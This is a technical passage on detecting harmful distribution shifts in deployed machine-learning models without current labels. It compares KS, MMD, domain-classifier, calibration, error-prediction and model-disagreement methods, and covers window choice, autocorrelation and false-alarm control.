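The best-known comparison of representations is by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. They took two sets of small images, handwritten digits and photographs of objects, and altered the test images in various ways. They added noise, rotated or shifted images, removed examples of one class, or made adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They then tried each representation with one or more of three kinds of test, at a 5% significance level:

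- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes one feature at a time and finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values. With K features, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/K for at least one of them.
- The MMD test compares all features together.
- A domain classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones on half of the data. The test then checks whether its accuracy on the other half is better than chance.

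The next table gives the share of shifts that each combination detected.

| Representation and test | 20 new images | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS | 15% | 41% | 54% |
| Model outputs, KS | 28% | 51% | 70% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 15% | 32% | 55% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 27% | 45% | 61% |
| Model outputs, MMD | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Domain classifier | 3% | 28% | 51% |

The KS test on the model's outputs did best overall. MMD worked best on representations from an untrained autoencoder, here a network with random weights that reduces each image to 32 numbers. The averages include some very faint shifts. With the faintest noise, the best KS test raised an alarm in only 10% of cases, even with 10,000 images. The results may also understate what MMD can do, because Rabanser and colleagues set its bandwidth by the median rule.

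Their test also raised an alarm on the original digit images, which were supposed to have been split randomly into training and test sets. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set, a real difference that did not harm the classifier.

### Per-feature tests, MMD and classifiers

A more recent comparison shows how much the best test depends on the shift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 normally distributed features and changed all of them slightly. It applied a batched method to MMD, the earth mover's distance (which measures how far one sample has to move to match the other) and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (which compares the samples' densities). The method cuts the windows into batches of 100 inputs, measures the distance from training batches to reference batches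 and to current batches, then applies a paired t-test to the differences. The next table gives the share of shifts each test missed with 5,000 inputs per window.

| Change in all features | KS | MMD | Earth mover's | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean up by 0.03 standard deviations | 13% | 52% | 93% | 97% |
| Variance up by 5% | 88% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation of 0.07 between features | 95% | 37% | 95% | 0% |

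The KS test missed 95% of the changes in correlation because each feature's own distribution stayed the same. It raised alarms on the other 5%, the rate expected by chance alone.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues gave every method about the same amount of computation. This limited the full MMD permutation test to 100 inputs per window, while the batched version could use 10,000, and the full test did much worse. The full test is still practical for a stream with only a few hundred inputs a day.

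Per-feature tests do better when a shift affects only a few of many features. Suppose again that the mean of one feature rises by half a standard deviation. To detect this shift half the time, the KS test with a Bonferroni correction needs roughly 210 inputs per window with 100 features and 330 with 10,000. MMD needs roughly 190 and 1,900. The unchanged features make the KS threshold stricter but add no noise to the test on the feature that changed. The KS test also shows which feature changed, and it takes little more computation than sorting each column.

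MMD does better when the relations between features shift. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, tested detectors on streams of embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its inputs) in windows of 200. An adversary tuned the change to evade tests based on the mean, the covariance, the density of nearest neighbours and the kurtosis. Those tests all missed it. Only an MMD test whose bandwidth matched the spatial scale of the change detected it, which is another reason to use several bandwidths.

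A domain classifier can learn complicated differences between old and new inputs, and it ranks inputs by how new they look, which helps an investigator find out what changed. However, it needs a lot of data, because the inputs used for training cannot also be used for testing, and it must be retrained for each new window. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, splits the data evenly between training and testing, and gets the p-value by shuffling the labels that mark inputs as old or new.

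Accuracy is also a poor measure of rare changes. If a new type of fraud makes up 1% of current payments, even the best possible classifier can identify only those payments as current and has to guess the rest. On equal numbers of old and current payments, its accuracy is 50.5%. To have an even chance of distinguishing that from 50%, the test needs about 27,000 held-out payments, half of them current. At 300 a day, collecting the current ones takes 45 days, which is longer than the 30-day label delay.

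Running a KS test and an MMD test side by side, each at a 2.5% significance level, is probably a sensible default for tabular data. An operator with a record of past shifts could also train a model to combine the results of several tests. Tan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the results of four tests from cases where the answer was known. It was right in 67.8% of new cases, compared with 57.5% for the best single test, with false alarm rates of about 5% for both. Averaging the four p-values was right in only 23.1% of cases. The new cases contained the same kinds of shift as the training cases, so the gain from logistic regression could be smaller for an unfamiliar shift.

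### Choosing the windows

The length of the current window affects how small a shift a test can detect and how quickly. Suppose 300 inputs arrive each day and the operator tests for a change in one feature's mean at the 5% level, with a reference window as long as the current one. If the mean suddenly rises by half a standard deviation, the test detects the rise by the end of day 1 with a one-day window. With a 30-day window, it takes about two days because most of the inputs in the window still predate the rise.

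If the mean rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, the one-day test raises an alarm on about 9% of days, hardly more than its false alarm rate. The 30-day window has an even chance of detecting the shift by day 18, 12 days before the first useful label arrives.

The same dilution affects MMD. If a fraction f of the current window comes from the new distribution, MMD is f times its full value, and MMD² is f² times its full value. One day after the shift, 1/30 of the inputs in a 30-day window come from the new distribution, so MMD² is 1/900 of its full value.

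*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual trade-off in window size, where too small a window makes the detector overreact to noise and too large a window delays detection. The overreaction comes from using a fixed threshold. With a permutation test, short windows cause the detector to miss small shifts instead.

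The reference window can be fixed or moving. Suppose a feature's mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day. An operator who compares each day with the day before is looking for a difference of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.08, and will almost never notice the drift. If the first day is the fixed reference, the difference after 30 days is 0.3, nearly four times the standard error. A moving reference made up of the previous 30 days has an average age of 15.5 days, so the difference levels off at 0.155 however long the drift continues.

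A fixed reference is therefore better at detecting gradual change. The natural choice is data representative of what the current model was trained on, and the Renate manual suggests the validation set from the model's last training. Validation data are safer than training data because a network often gives more confident outputs for examples it trained on, and a test could wrongly flag that difference as a shift.

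A fixed reference makes ordinary cycles look like shifts too. A Sunday will differ from an average day, and December from June. Comparing whole weeks, or the same season in different years, removes much of this variation.

Some methods replace the window with weights that decrease as inputs age. In *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, Jiang and Bodenham (2026) multiply the weight of every old input by a forgetting factor λ each time a new one arrives. With a constant λ, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) inputs, which is 199 for λ = 0.99 and 19 for λ = 0.9. Their detector lowers λ when new inputs are far from the weighted mean embedding and raises it once the data stabilize.

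The detector's score is the squared length of the mean embedding, not its distance from an earlier one. With a Gaussian kernel, if the whole distribution moves without changing shape, this length eventually returns to its original value, so the detector can detect the shift only while the average still mixes old and new inputs.

### Inputs that resemble their neighbours

Inputs that arrive close together on a live stream may be related, as when one customer makes five payments in a row or a heatwave affects a week of electricity demand. The current window then contains less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated inputs would. A permutation test shuffles the inputs and breaks up these runs, so the mock windows differ less from each other than two real periods do, and the threshold is too low.

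If each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on, the variance of a long window's mean is three times what it would be with independent inputs. A test of means that assumes independence and is set to a 5% false alarm rate will actually have a rate of about 26%.

*DOMIC* (2026), which tests for changes in the dependence between series, reports a very similar figure of 24.5% for the share of runs in which ordinary permutation raised false alarms on autocorrelated series without any change. Block permutation, which cuts the series into blocks and shuffles the blocks intact, lowered the rate to between 3.5% and 5%.

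Blocks keep related neighbours together, but they reduce the number of possible splits. With 300 inputs in each window, blocks of 50 give 12 blocks and 924 ways to divide them equally, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. Blocks of 100 give only 20 ways, which is too few. If a whole day has to serve as one block, comparing one new day with 30 old ones gives 31 splits, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/31, or about 0.032.

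The test can also lose much of its power. In another experiment in *DOMIC*, block permutation raised an alarm in 7.0% of series with a moderate change, about as often as in series with no change.

The wild bootstrap avoids shuffling altogether. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, pair the inputs x_i and y_i of two equal windows and write MMD² as the average over all i and j of

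h_ij = k(x_i, x_j) + k(y_i, y_j) − k(x_i, y_j) − k(x_j, y_i)

The operator then estimates the threshold as follows:

1. Generate a series of random multipliers, W_t = e^(−1/L) W_{t−1} + √(1 − e^(−2/L)) ε_t, where each ε_t is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.
2. Compute the average of W_i W_j h_ij over all pairs.
3. Repeat with many new series of multipliers, and take the value that 5% of these averages exceed as the threshold.

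The multipliers have a mean of zero, so they remove the effect of any real shift from the simulated scores and leave random variation. Neighbouring multipliers are correlated, so the simulated scores keep the effect of related inputs. The length L controls how far this correlation extends. With L = 20, it falls to 0.37 between multipliers 20 inputs apart.

Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate approaches its target as the windows grow, provided that dependence between observations fades quickly enough over time and the reference and current windows are independent of each other. With small windows, the rate may differ from its target. Leaving a gap between the two windows makes their independence more plausible.

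Many monitoring guides don't address dependence between observations in a live stream. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list 11 two-sample tests for medical models, including KS and MMD, all of which assume independent data. A simple check is to run the detector on past data from a period with no known drift and count the alarms. The count is only a guide, because the timing of drift in real data is usually unknown (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*). That framework therefore inserts artificial drifts into real streams, and an operator can do the same with old data to measure the detection delay.

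### Testing every day

A correct test still raises false alarms if the operator runs it often enough. With independent daily tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%, and the expected number of false alarms is 1.5. Tests that share one reference window are not independent. The expected number stays the same, but an unrepresentative reference window can set off alarms day after day.

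For a fixed period, the operator can divide the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. For example, running each of thirty tests at a threshold of 0.05/30, or about 0.17%, keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. The permutation test then needs at least 599 shuffles, because with fewer its smallest possible p-value is above the threshold.

Monitoring usually has no end date, so statisticians describe a detector's false alarms by its average run length, the expected time to a false alarm when nothing changes. For independent daily tests, this is one divided by the daily false alarm rate, or 20 days at 5%. An average run length of one year requires a daily rate of 1/365, about 0.27%. Even then, the probability of a false alarm within the first year is 63%.

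False alarms increase with the number of features or customer groups tested. An operator who tests 50 of them separately each day at the 5% level can expect 2.5 false alarms daily. Dolin and colleagues recommend online methods that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

Thresholds are harder to calculate when the detector tests after every input instead of once a day, because successive windows overlap almost completely. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) uses simulation to set a separate threshold for each time step, so that the risk of a false alarm is the same at every step and the average run length matches its target. It also reduces the computation needed to update MMD from quadratic to linear in the size of the reference window.

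Researchers have built several detectors for streams. *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm* (2024) describes the scan B-statistic, which compares the newest block of inputs with several reference blocks, averages the MMD² values and divides by their standard deviation. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) combines MMD with the cumulative sum, a classic method that adds up small signs of change over time. It also proves bounds on the detection delay and the time to a false alarm.

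The operator still has to choose a block length for the scan B-statistic. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, remove that choice by comparing the newest 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on inputs with everything before them. After 9,000 inputs, this takes only 13 comparisons. Random Fourier features turn each input into a list of sines and cosines whose products approximate the kernel, so the program can store sums of these lists instead of the inputs. With n inputs so far and w in the newest group, the detector raises an alarm when

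√(w(n − w)/n) × MMD > √2 + √(2 ln(4γ log₂(2γ)))

This threshold guarantees an average run length of at least γ inputs for any distribution. At 300 inputs a day, one false alarm a year corresponds to γ = 109,500 and a threshold of about 7.05. The earlier shift of half a standard deviation in a single feature had an MMD² of 0.047. With a long history, this detector needs roughly 1,000 new inputs, or three to four days, to find that shift. A daily permutation test at the 0.27% level would normally find it on the first day.

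The guarantee therefore delays detection by a few days in this example. In their experiments, Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun used simulated thresholds instead, and their detector had a shorter average delay than the scan B-statistic and two other kernel methods.

The guarantee also assumes independent inputs, and inputs that depend on each other will cause false alarms more often than planned. *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (2022) proves bounds for one kind of dependent stream, a Markov chain that quickly forgets its starting point. For most business data, it is probably more practical to set the threshold by simulation, using long blocks of past inputs.

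### After an alarm

The operator cannot tell from an alarm on the inputs whether the model has become less accurate. The first thing to check is whether the data pipeline has broken, for example because a field has changed its units. If the shift is real, the split with the highest score gives a rough estimate of when it began and therefore which inputs reflect the new conditions.

After detecting a change, the detector by Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun drops the data from before it and continues with the rest. A fixed reference would set off the same alarm every day. But a new reference takes time to collect. At 300 inputs a day, collecting 3,000 takes ten days, and until then the detector will miss small shifts. If the alarm was false, the operator has discarded a good reference.

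If the operator resets the detector after a shift, the new inputs become the reference and no longer raise alarms. The model may still be making extra mistakes on them, which can't be measured until the labels arrive. The operator should therefore keep the original reference until someone has updated the model or confirmed that it still works, and use the new one only to look for further changes.

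## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without current labels

After an alarm signals a shift in the inputs, the operator still has to find out whether the shift is harmful, meaning that it has raised the model's error above an agreed limit. If the shift is harmless, the operator can usually leave the model alone. Several methods estimate the error before the labels arrive, but each must assume something about the missing labels, because the inputs alone don't determine the error.

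### A harmful shift that the inputs cannot reveal

Suppose that each input is either 0 or 1, that the two are equally common, and that the model is right 90% of the time for both. Then the relation between input and label reverses for input 1, so the model is right only 10% of the time there. Its accuracy falls to

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

Half the inputs are still 0 and half are still 1, so the MMD is zero.

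Suppose instead that the relation stays the same, but 90% of the inputs are 0 and 10% are 1. The accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is still 90%. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, MMD² is 0.4² × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607), or about 0.126. With 100 inputs in each window, a permutation test would almost certainly raise an alarm.

The test therefore raises an alarm for the harmless shift and misses the harmful one. Because the reversal doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, it doesn't change the distribution of the model's predictions, confidence scores or internal features either, so Song's proof rules out every detector that doesn't use labels, not only this test.

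The same argument applies to estimates of accuracy. The true accuracy is 90% before the reversal and 50% after it, but a label-free estimate has the same distribution in both cases, so it must be wrong by an average of at least 20 percentage points in one of them.

Unlabelled data can reveal a change in the relation between inputs and labels only if the distribution of the inputs changes too (Indrė Žliobaitė, *Change with Delayed Labeling: When Is It Detectable?*, 2010).

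Many harmful shifts change the inputs. For example, a lender may start to receive more applications of a kind that its model has always judged badly. The methods below can detect this harm because the model still makes the same kinds of mistakes that the operator found using old labels.

### Estimating accuracy from calibrated probabilities

Most classifiers give a probability for each class. These probabilities are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies, so that about 80% of payments with a fraud probability of 0.8 are fraudulent. Before any labels arrive, an operator can use calibrated probabilities to estimate how many predictions are correct.

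Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 payments, with an average fraud probability of 0.6, and approves the other 900, with an average of 0.02. The operator can expect 60 frauds among the flagged payments and 18 among the approved ones. Estimated precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 60%. Estimated recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, is 60/78, or 77%. Estimated accuracy is (60 + 882)/1,000, or 94.2%.

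Prati and de Faria build this estimate into a running table of predictions against true classes:

1. Fit a calibration map from the model's scores to class probabilities, using the labels that have arrived. Platt scaling, for instance, fits a logistic curve.
2. When the model makes a prediction, apply the map to its score and store the resulting probabilities.
3. Add the prediction to the table as fractional counts. A flagged payment with a fraud probability of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the correct flags and 0.4 to the false ones.
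4. When the label arrives, subtract those fractions and add the true outcome.

Write y_k for the true label of prediction k as a list of zeros with a single 1, ỹ_k for its stored probabilities, p_k for the prediction and w_k for its weight, which can decrease with age. The table then differs from the one with every label by

Σ w_k (y_k − ỹ_k) p_kᵀ

where the sum runs over the predictions without labels. Its expected value is zero if the probabilities are calibrated for those predictions and if, given the score and the prediction, the arrival of a label does not depend on what the label is.

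Calibration often fails when the data shift. In the two-value example, the method correctly estimates 90% accuracy when the input mix changes, but it also estimates 90% after the reversal, when accuracy is actually 50%.

Label shift causes smaller errors in the estimate. In the old data from the flu example, 64% of patients with a fever have flu, compared with 2.3% of those without one. When flu rises from 10% to 30% of patients, 27.5% of patients have a fever, and the estimated error rate is 0.275 × 0.36 + 0.725 × 0.023, or 11.6%. The true rate rises from 6.5% to 9.5%, so the estimate correctly rises, but by too much. Estimated recall rises to 91%, although the model still catches only 80% of flu cases.

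Even covariate shift can make a model miscalibrated if one score covers different kinds of input. Suppose half the payments with a score of 0.6 have a 40% risk of fraud and the other half have an 80% risk. If the riskier kind becomes more common, the average risk at that score rises above 60%, although the risk within each kind has not changed.

Raw scores are a poor substitute for calibrated probabilities. On a stream of about 539,000 flights, Prati and de Faria's uncalibrated model averaged 73% confidence but was right 64% of the time. Platt scaling reduced the gap to one percentage point. In one of their simulations, each 10 points of calibration error changed the error in estimated recall by about 3.5 points.

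Late labels can correct the table only if they arrive while the predictions they belong to still have some weight in it. In a simulation with a window of 100 cases and an average delay of 150, predictions left the window before their labels arrived, so the estimate relied entirely on the model's calibrated probabilities. Its average error in recall was only 0.008, but the relation between inputs and labels never changed in that simulation. An operator who uses a one-week window with a 30-day label delay also relies entirely on those probabilities, but can't assume that the relation will stay the same.

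### When the model decides which labels come back

A model's predictions can prevent some labels from ever arriving. Suppose 100 payments are fraudulent and the model flags 60 of them. The company blocks every flagged payment and investigates a random 10% of them, while customers eventually report the 40 frauds that went through. The company then has confirmed labels for 6 flagged frauds and 40 missed ones, so it measures recall as 6/46, or 13%, when the true recall is 60%.

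One remedy is inverse-propensity weighting, which weights each verified case by 1 divided by its probability of getting a label. Each investigated fraud then counts ten times, and recall is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, the correct value. The other is to use calibrated probabilities for the unlabelled cases, as above.

Prati and de Faria compared these methods on a simulated credit stream. The next table gives the average error in recall over 200 runs. In the middle column, investigators looked at 30% of the true positives among flagged cases but only 5% of the negatives, as might happen if they follow their suspicions. In the last column, they picked 10% at random, but positives took about 60 steps to confirm and negatives only 5.

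| Method | Random 10% check | Check depends on true label | Random check, positives confirmed late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified cases only | −0.43 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| Inverse weighting by the model's decision | −0.03 | +0.23 | not tested |
| Calibrated probabilities | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.09 |

With random checks, inverse weighting had little bias, but its estimates varied over five times as much between runs as the calibrated estimate. When investigators checked the cases they found suspicious, weights based only on the model's decision were badly wrong.

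The calibrated estimate did better throughout the table, but it can also do worse than the verified cases alone. When every case eventually got a label and only the delays differed between classes, the verified cases alone gave a recall error of −0.003, while the calibrated estimate was off by 0.055. The class with shorter delays was overrepresented among the labels received so far, which distorted the calibration map.

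The results on real data were more mixed. Prati and de Faria took 284,807 card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent, and hid the labels of most flagged payments. When they used raw scores in place of the missing labels, they estimated an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.95, but the true value was 0.012. The estimate was too high because nearly all the missing labels belonged to flagged payments, and the raw scores matched the flags.

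Platt scaling corrected most of this error. Over 15 runs without label delay, the average error in recall was −0.01, compared with −0.43 for verified cases alone. When labels arrived about 300 payments late, however, the error with Platt scaling grew to −0.14, and the estimate of F1 was about two thirds too low. Inverse weighting was almost unbiased with and without the delay because the experimenters knew the exact probability of each check.

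A company that blocks every flagged payment should therefore investigate a random sample of those payments and record the probability of selection. Without this sample, no one can check whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated for flagged payments. Inverse weighting is probably safer when the sample contains many frauds, while calibrated probabilities are probably safer when it contains few. With a memory that held fewer than two frauds on average, inverse weighting gave a recall error of −0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.41.

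### Predicting the model's mistakes

A second model can learn to predict where the deployed model makes mistakes. Turning its predictions into an alarm requires a test for a rise in error. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents such a test for streams with labels.

The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the model's average error after deployment exceeds an upper bound on its error before deployment, plus a tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. The operator can therefore check after every label and still keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%.

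The test also works with late labels, but then the alarm is late too. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the true errors with predicted ones. Their error predictors were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error on the calibration data, so averaging the predicted errors would be unreliable. Their method only asks the predictor to separate large errors from small ones:

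1. Train an error predictor on labelled cases that the deployed model was not trained on.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a limit above which a true error counts as large, and a limit above which the predictor flags an input. Among the pairs of limits where less than 20% of flags are wrong, take the pair that catches the largest share of large errors.
3. In use, track the share of all inputs so far that the predictor flags.
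4. Subtract the share of inputs that it flagged wrongly in step 2, and subtract a margin for chance. The result is a lower bound on the share of large errors.
5. Raise an alarm when this bound exceeds the share of large errors in step 2, plus a margin and a tolerance.

Step 4 works because the share of large errors is at least the share of correct flags, which equals the share of all flags minus the share of wrong ones. Nobody can count the wrong flags without labels, so the method assumes that their share of all inputs has not risen above its level in step 2. If that assumption holds and the inputs are independent, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level. The theorem does not guarantee that the test will detect a harmful shift.

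For example, suppose 10% of the calibration cases have large errors, and the predictor correctly flags 6.8% of all cases and wrongly flags another 1.2%. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points. If the predictor now flags 20% of inputs, the lower bound is 20 − 1.2 − 4.3 = 14.5%, minus a further margin that shrinks as inputs accumulate. The alarm threshold is 10 + 4.3 = 14.3%, so the alarm triggers only once the further margin falls below about 0.2 points, which takes a very large number of inputs.

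Amoukou and colleagues therefore also propose a more sensitive version, which compares the bound with the share of correct flags in step 2 instead of with the share of all large errors. In the example, the threshold is then 6.8 + 4.3 = 11.1%, and the further margin only has to fall below 3.4 points. The experiments below use this version.

The assumption about wrong flags can fail even if the flags remain as accurate as before. In the example, 15% of the flags were wrong. If that proportion stays the same while the predictor flags 20% of inputs instead of 8%, wrong flags rise from 1.2% to 3% of all inputs. The test then overstates the share of large errors, though in this case the shift is harmful. A false alarm is more likely if the new inputs only look difficult, for example because a new group of customers has habits that are unusual but easy to predict. In the two-value example, the predictor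 would flag the same inputs before and after the reversal, so the test would almost certainly miss the reversal.

The test also becomes slower to detect a shift as its history grows, because it averages over all inputs since monitoring began. Suppose 10% of inputs have large errors for 300 days, and then the share doubles to 20%. The overall average takes another 75 days to reach 12%, and by then the labels from the first 45 days of the shift have arrived. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then covers only the average run length.

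Amoukou and colleagues generated more than 7,000 shifts in data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health by removing most of one subgroup from the training data and gradually reintroducing it in the deployment data. Their test detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. For each method, a shift counted as harmful if the same kind of test raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the two methods were not scored on exactly the same harmful shifts.

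These shifts suit an error predictor because the harm comes from inputs that the model rarely saw in training. A harder experiment used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Models trained on one state in 2014 made predictions for other states and later years, where the relation between the inputs and income may also have differed. The test detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but averaging the predicted errors detected 1%. Only 1.9% of the test's alarms were false, and the average alarm came 427 inputs after the shift, which is less than two days at 300 inputs a day.

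An alarm from this test is therefore good evidence of harm, but silence tells the operator little.

*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to card fraud. Its system, PRODEM, trains a meta-model to predict the fraud model's errors on payments made after the fraud model's training period. This should help if models tend to fail in similar ways as they age, though a new kind of fraud may not follow the old pattern. On two private datasets from a payment network, PRODEM detected failing models before the labels arrived and did better than statistical tests and recent drift detectors. It also detected rises in false positives, which can block honest customers' payments.

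### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to look for inputs whose correct label the training data don't determine. Many different classifiers may fit the training data equally well. They will usually agree on familiar inputs, but if they start to disagree on new ones, the deployed model's predictions on those inputs may be little better than guesses.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a method called D3M. It does not need the training data once the model is in use, which helps when privacy rules restrict access to patient records:

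1. Train a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the class scores instead of fixed values.
2. Draw a batch of held-out inputs from before the shift. Sample many alternative sets of predictions for the batch, and record the largest share on which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions.
3. Repeat step 2 many times to find how large this maximum usually is.
4. Compute the same maximum for a batch of live inputs, and raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the earlier values.

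With that percentile, about 10% of checks raise an alarm when nothing has changed, so an operator who checks every day needs a stricter threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove guarantees for an idealised version, which searches all classifiers that fit the training data well instead of sampling a few. Its false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level when a shift does not increase disagreement. The number of live inputs it needs to detect a harmful shift is at most proportional to

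1/(ξ − 2ε)²

where ε is the deployed model's original error rate and ξ is the largest increase in disagreement between it and any of those classifiers. If ξ is 30%, a model with a 10% error rate needs about four times as many inputs as one with a 5% error rate.

The guarantees assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so they do not cover concept drift. Detection can also fail without concept drift. If the classifiers already disagree as much on the old inputs as on the new ones, the idealised version detects harm at a rate of the same order as its false alarm rate, however many inputs it has. It can also raise an alarm when the classifiers disagree but the deployed model is right.

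Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that lower accuracy. The heart disease data come from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals. The next table gives the share of checks that detected each shift at a 10% significance level. Detectron (Ginsberg and colleagues, 2023) also uses disagreement, but it needs the training data and further training during each check.

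| Data | Inputs per check | D3M | Detectron | MMD with a deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 9% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40% | 37% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 5% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89% | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 99% | 96% | 69% |

Both disagreement methods detected shifts far more often than MMD with such small batches. On the heart disease data, D3M's detection rate with 50 inputs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

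A monitor also has to ignore harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to later half-years. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, its performance clearly fell and D3M detected it, but so did the other methods they tried.

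### A simulated drift that labels reveal too late

Lafrance and colleagues simulated the kind of harm that none of these methods reliably finds. They started with a mental health survey of technology workers and a model that predicts whether a person has sought treatment. They then estimated a causal model from the survey, a set of equations that calculate each answer from the answers that influence it, and used it to generate new respondents.

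Lafrance and colleagues weakened the link between work interference and seeking treatment in 20 steps, to half its original strength. People whose mental health interfered with their work became less likely to seek treatment, while the distribution of the answers used as inputs stayed the same. The model's precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69. The lowest acceptable precision had been set at 0.70, and over 50 repetitions, precision fell below that when the link was on average 33% weaker (95% interval 21% to 44%).

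Three label-free monitors gave no reliable signal. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the three most important features never found a significant change. Neither did a check based on principal component analysis, which measures how well a few combinations of features can reproduce the inputs. The third monitor raised an alarm when the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, exceeded 0.1 for any of the 22 features. It raised alarms at 14 of the 21 points tested, including one where the link was only 5% weaker and precision was still 0.78. No input in the causal model depends on treatment, so these alarms can only have come from chance variation in the samples.

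They also tested a monitor with labels, which raised an alarm whenever precision was more than five percentage points below its starting value. At 300 cases a day and 500 cases per step, the 20 steps cover about five weeks.

| Label delay | First alarm | Alarm at every step from |
|---|---|---|
| None | Step 6, about day 10 | Step 10, about day 17 |
| One week | Step 10, about day 17 | Step 14, about day 23 |
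| One month | None in 20 steps | None in 20 steps |
| One year | None in 20 steps | None in 20 steps |

The alarm at step 6 may have been partly luck, since the monitor raised no alarm in the next three steps. If the simulation had continued, the same alarm would have come at step 24, about day 40, with a one-month delay, and after more than a year with a one-year delay.

The simulation is more useful before deployment, because it shows which links the model depends on. Lafrance and colleagues weakened the links for the five most important features in turn. Only weakening the link described above pushed precision below the limit. Each of the other four could be reduced by 50% without doing so. An operator could therefore focus early labeling on cases that involve the first link.

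A modest number of early labels can be enough to detect a harmful shift. An operator needs about 115 labelled positive predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 78% to 68% at the 5% level. At 20 labels a day, this takes six days. This approach works for fraud, where an investigator can examine a payment immediately, but not for loan defaults, which can't be confirmed until they happen.

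### Using late labels to identify the kind of drift

Once some labels arrive, the operator can check for concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. This helps in choosing a response, since retraining on new labels can correct for concept drift but may not help after a harmless covariate shift. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) presents a monitor that classifies concept drift as real change and harmless covariate shift as virtual change.

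It trains two classifiers to tell old cases from recent ones. One sees only the inputs, while the other sees the inputs and labels. If the labels help to tell old from recent, the relation has changed. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another,

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

where X is the input, Y is the label and Z records whether a case is old or recent. The first term on the right measures the change in the inputs, and the second measures the change in the relation. In the two-value example, the reversal gives 0 and 0.184, while the new input mix gives 0.102 and 0. The monitor reports a real drift if the second term is clearly above zero, and a virtual drift if only the first is.

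If the old and recent inputs barely overlap, no classifier can check whether the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. The monitor then marks the two windows as incomparable, and the operator has to collect new data.

Oda tested the method on 40 artificial streams of 20,000 cases, 30 of them with a change halfway through. It found every change, named each type correctly and raised no false alarms, though with only 40 runs the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 9%. On one kind of stream with real drift, retraining after the alarm raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. After virtual drift, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

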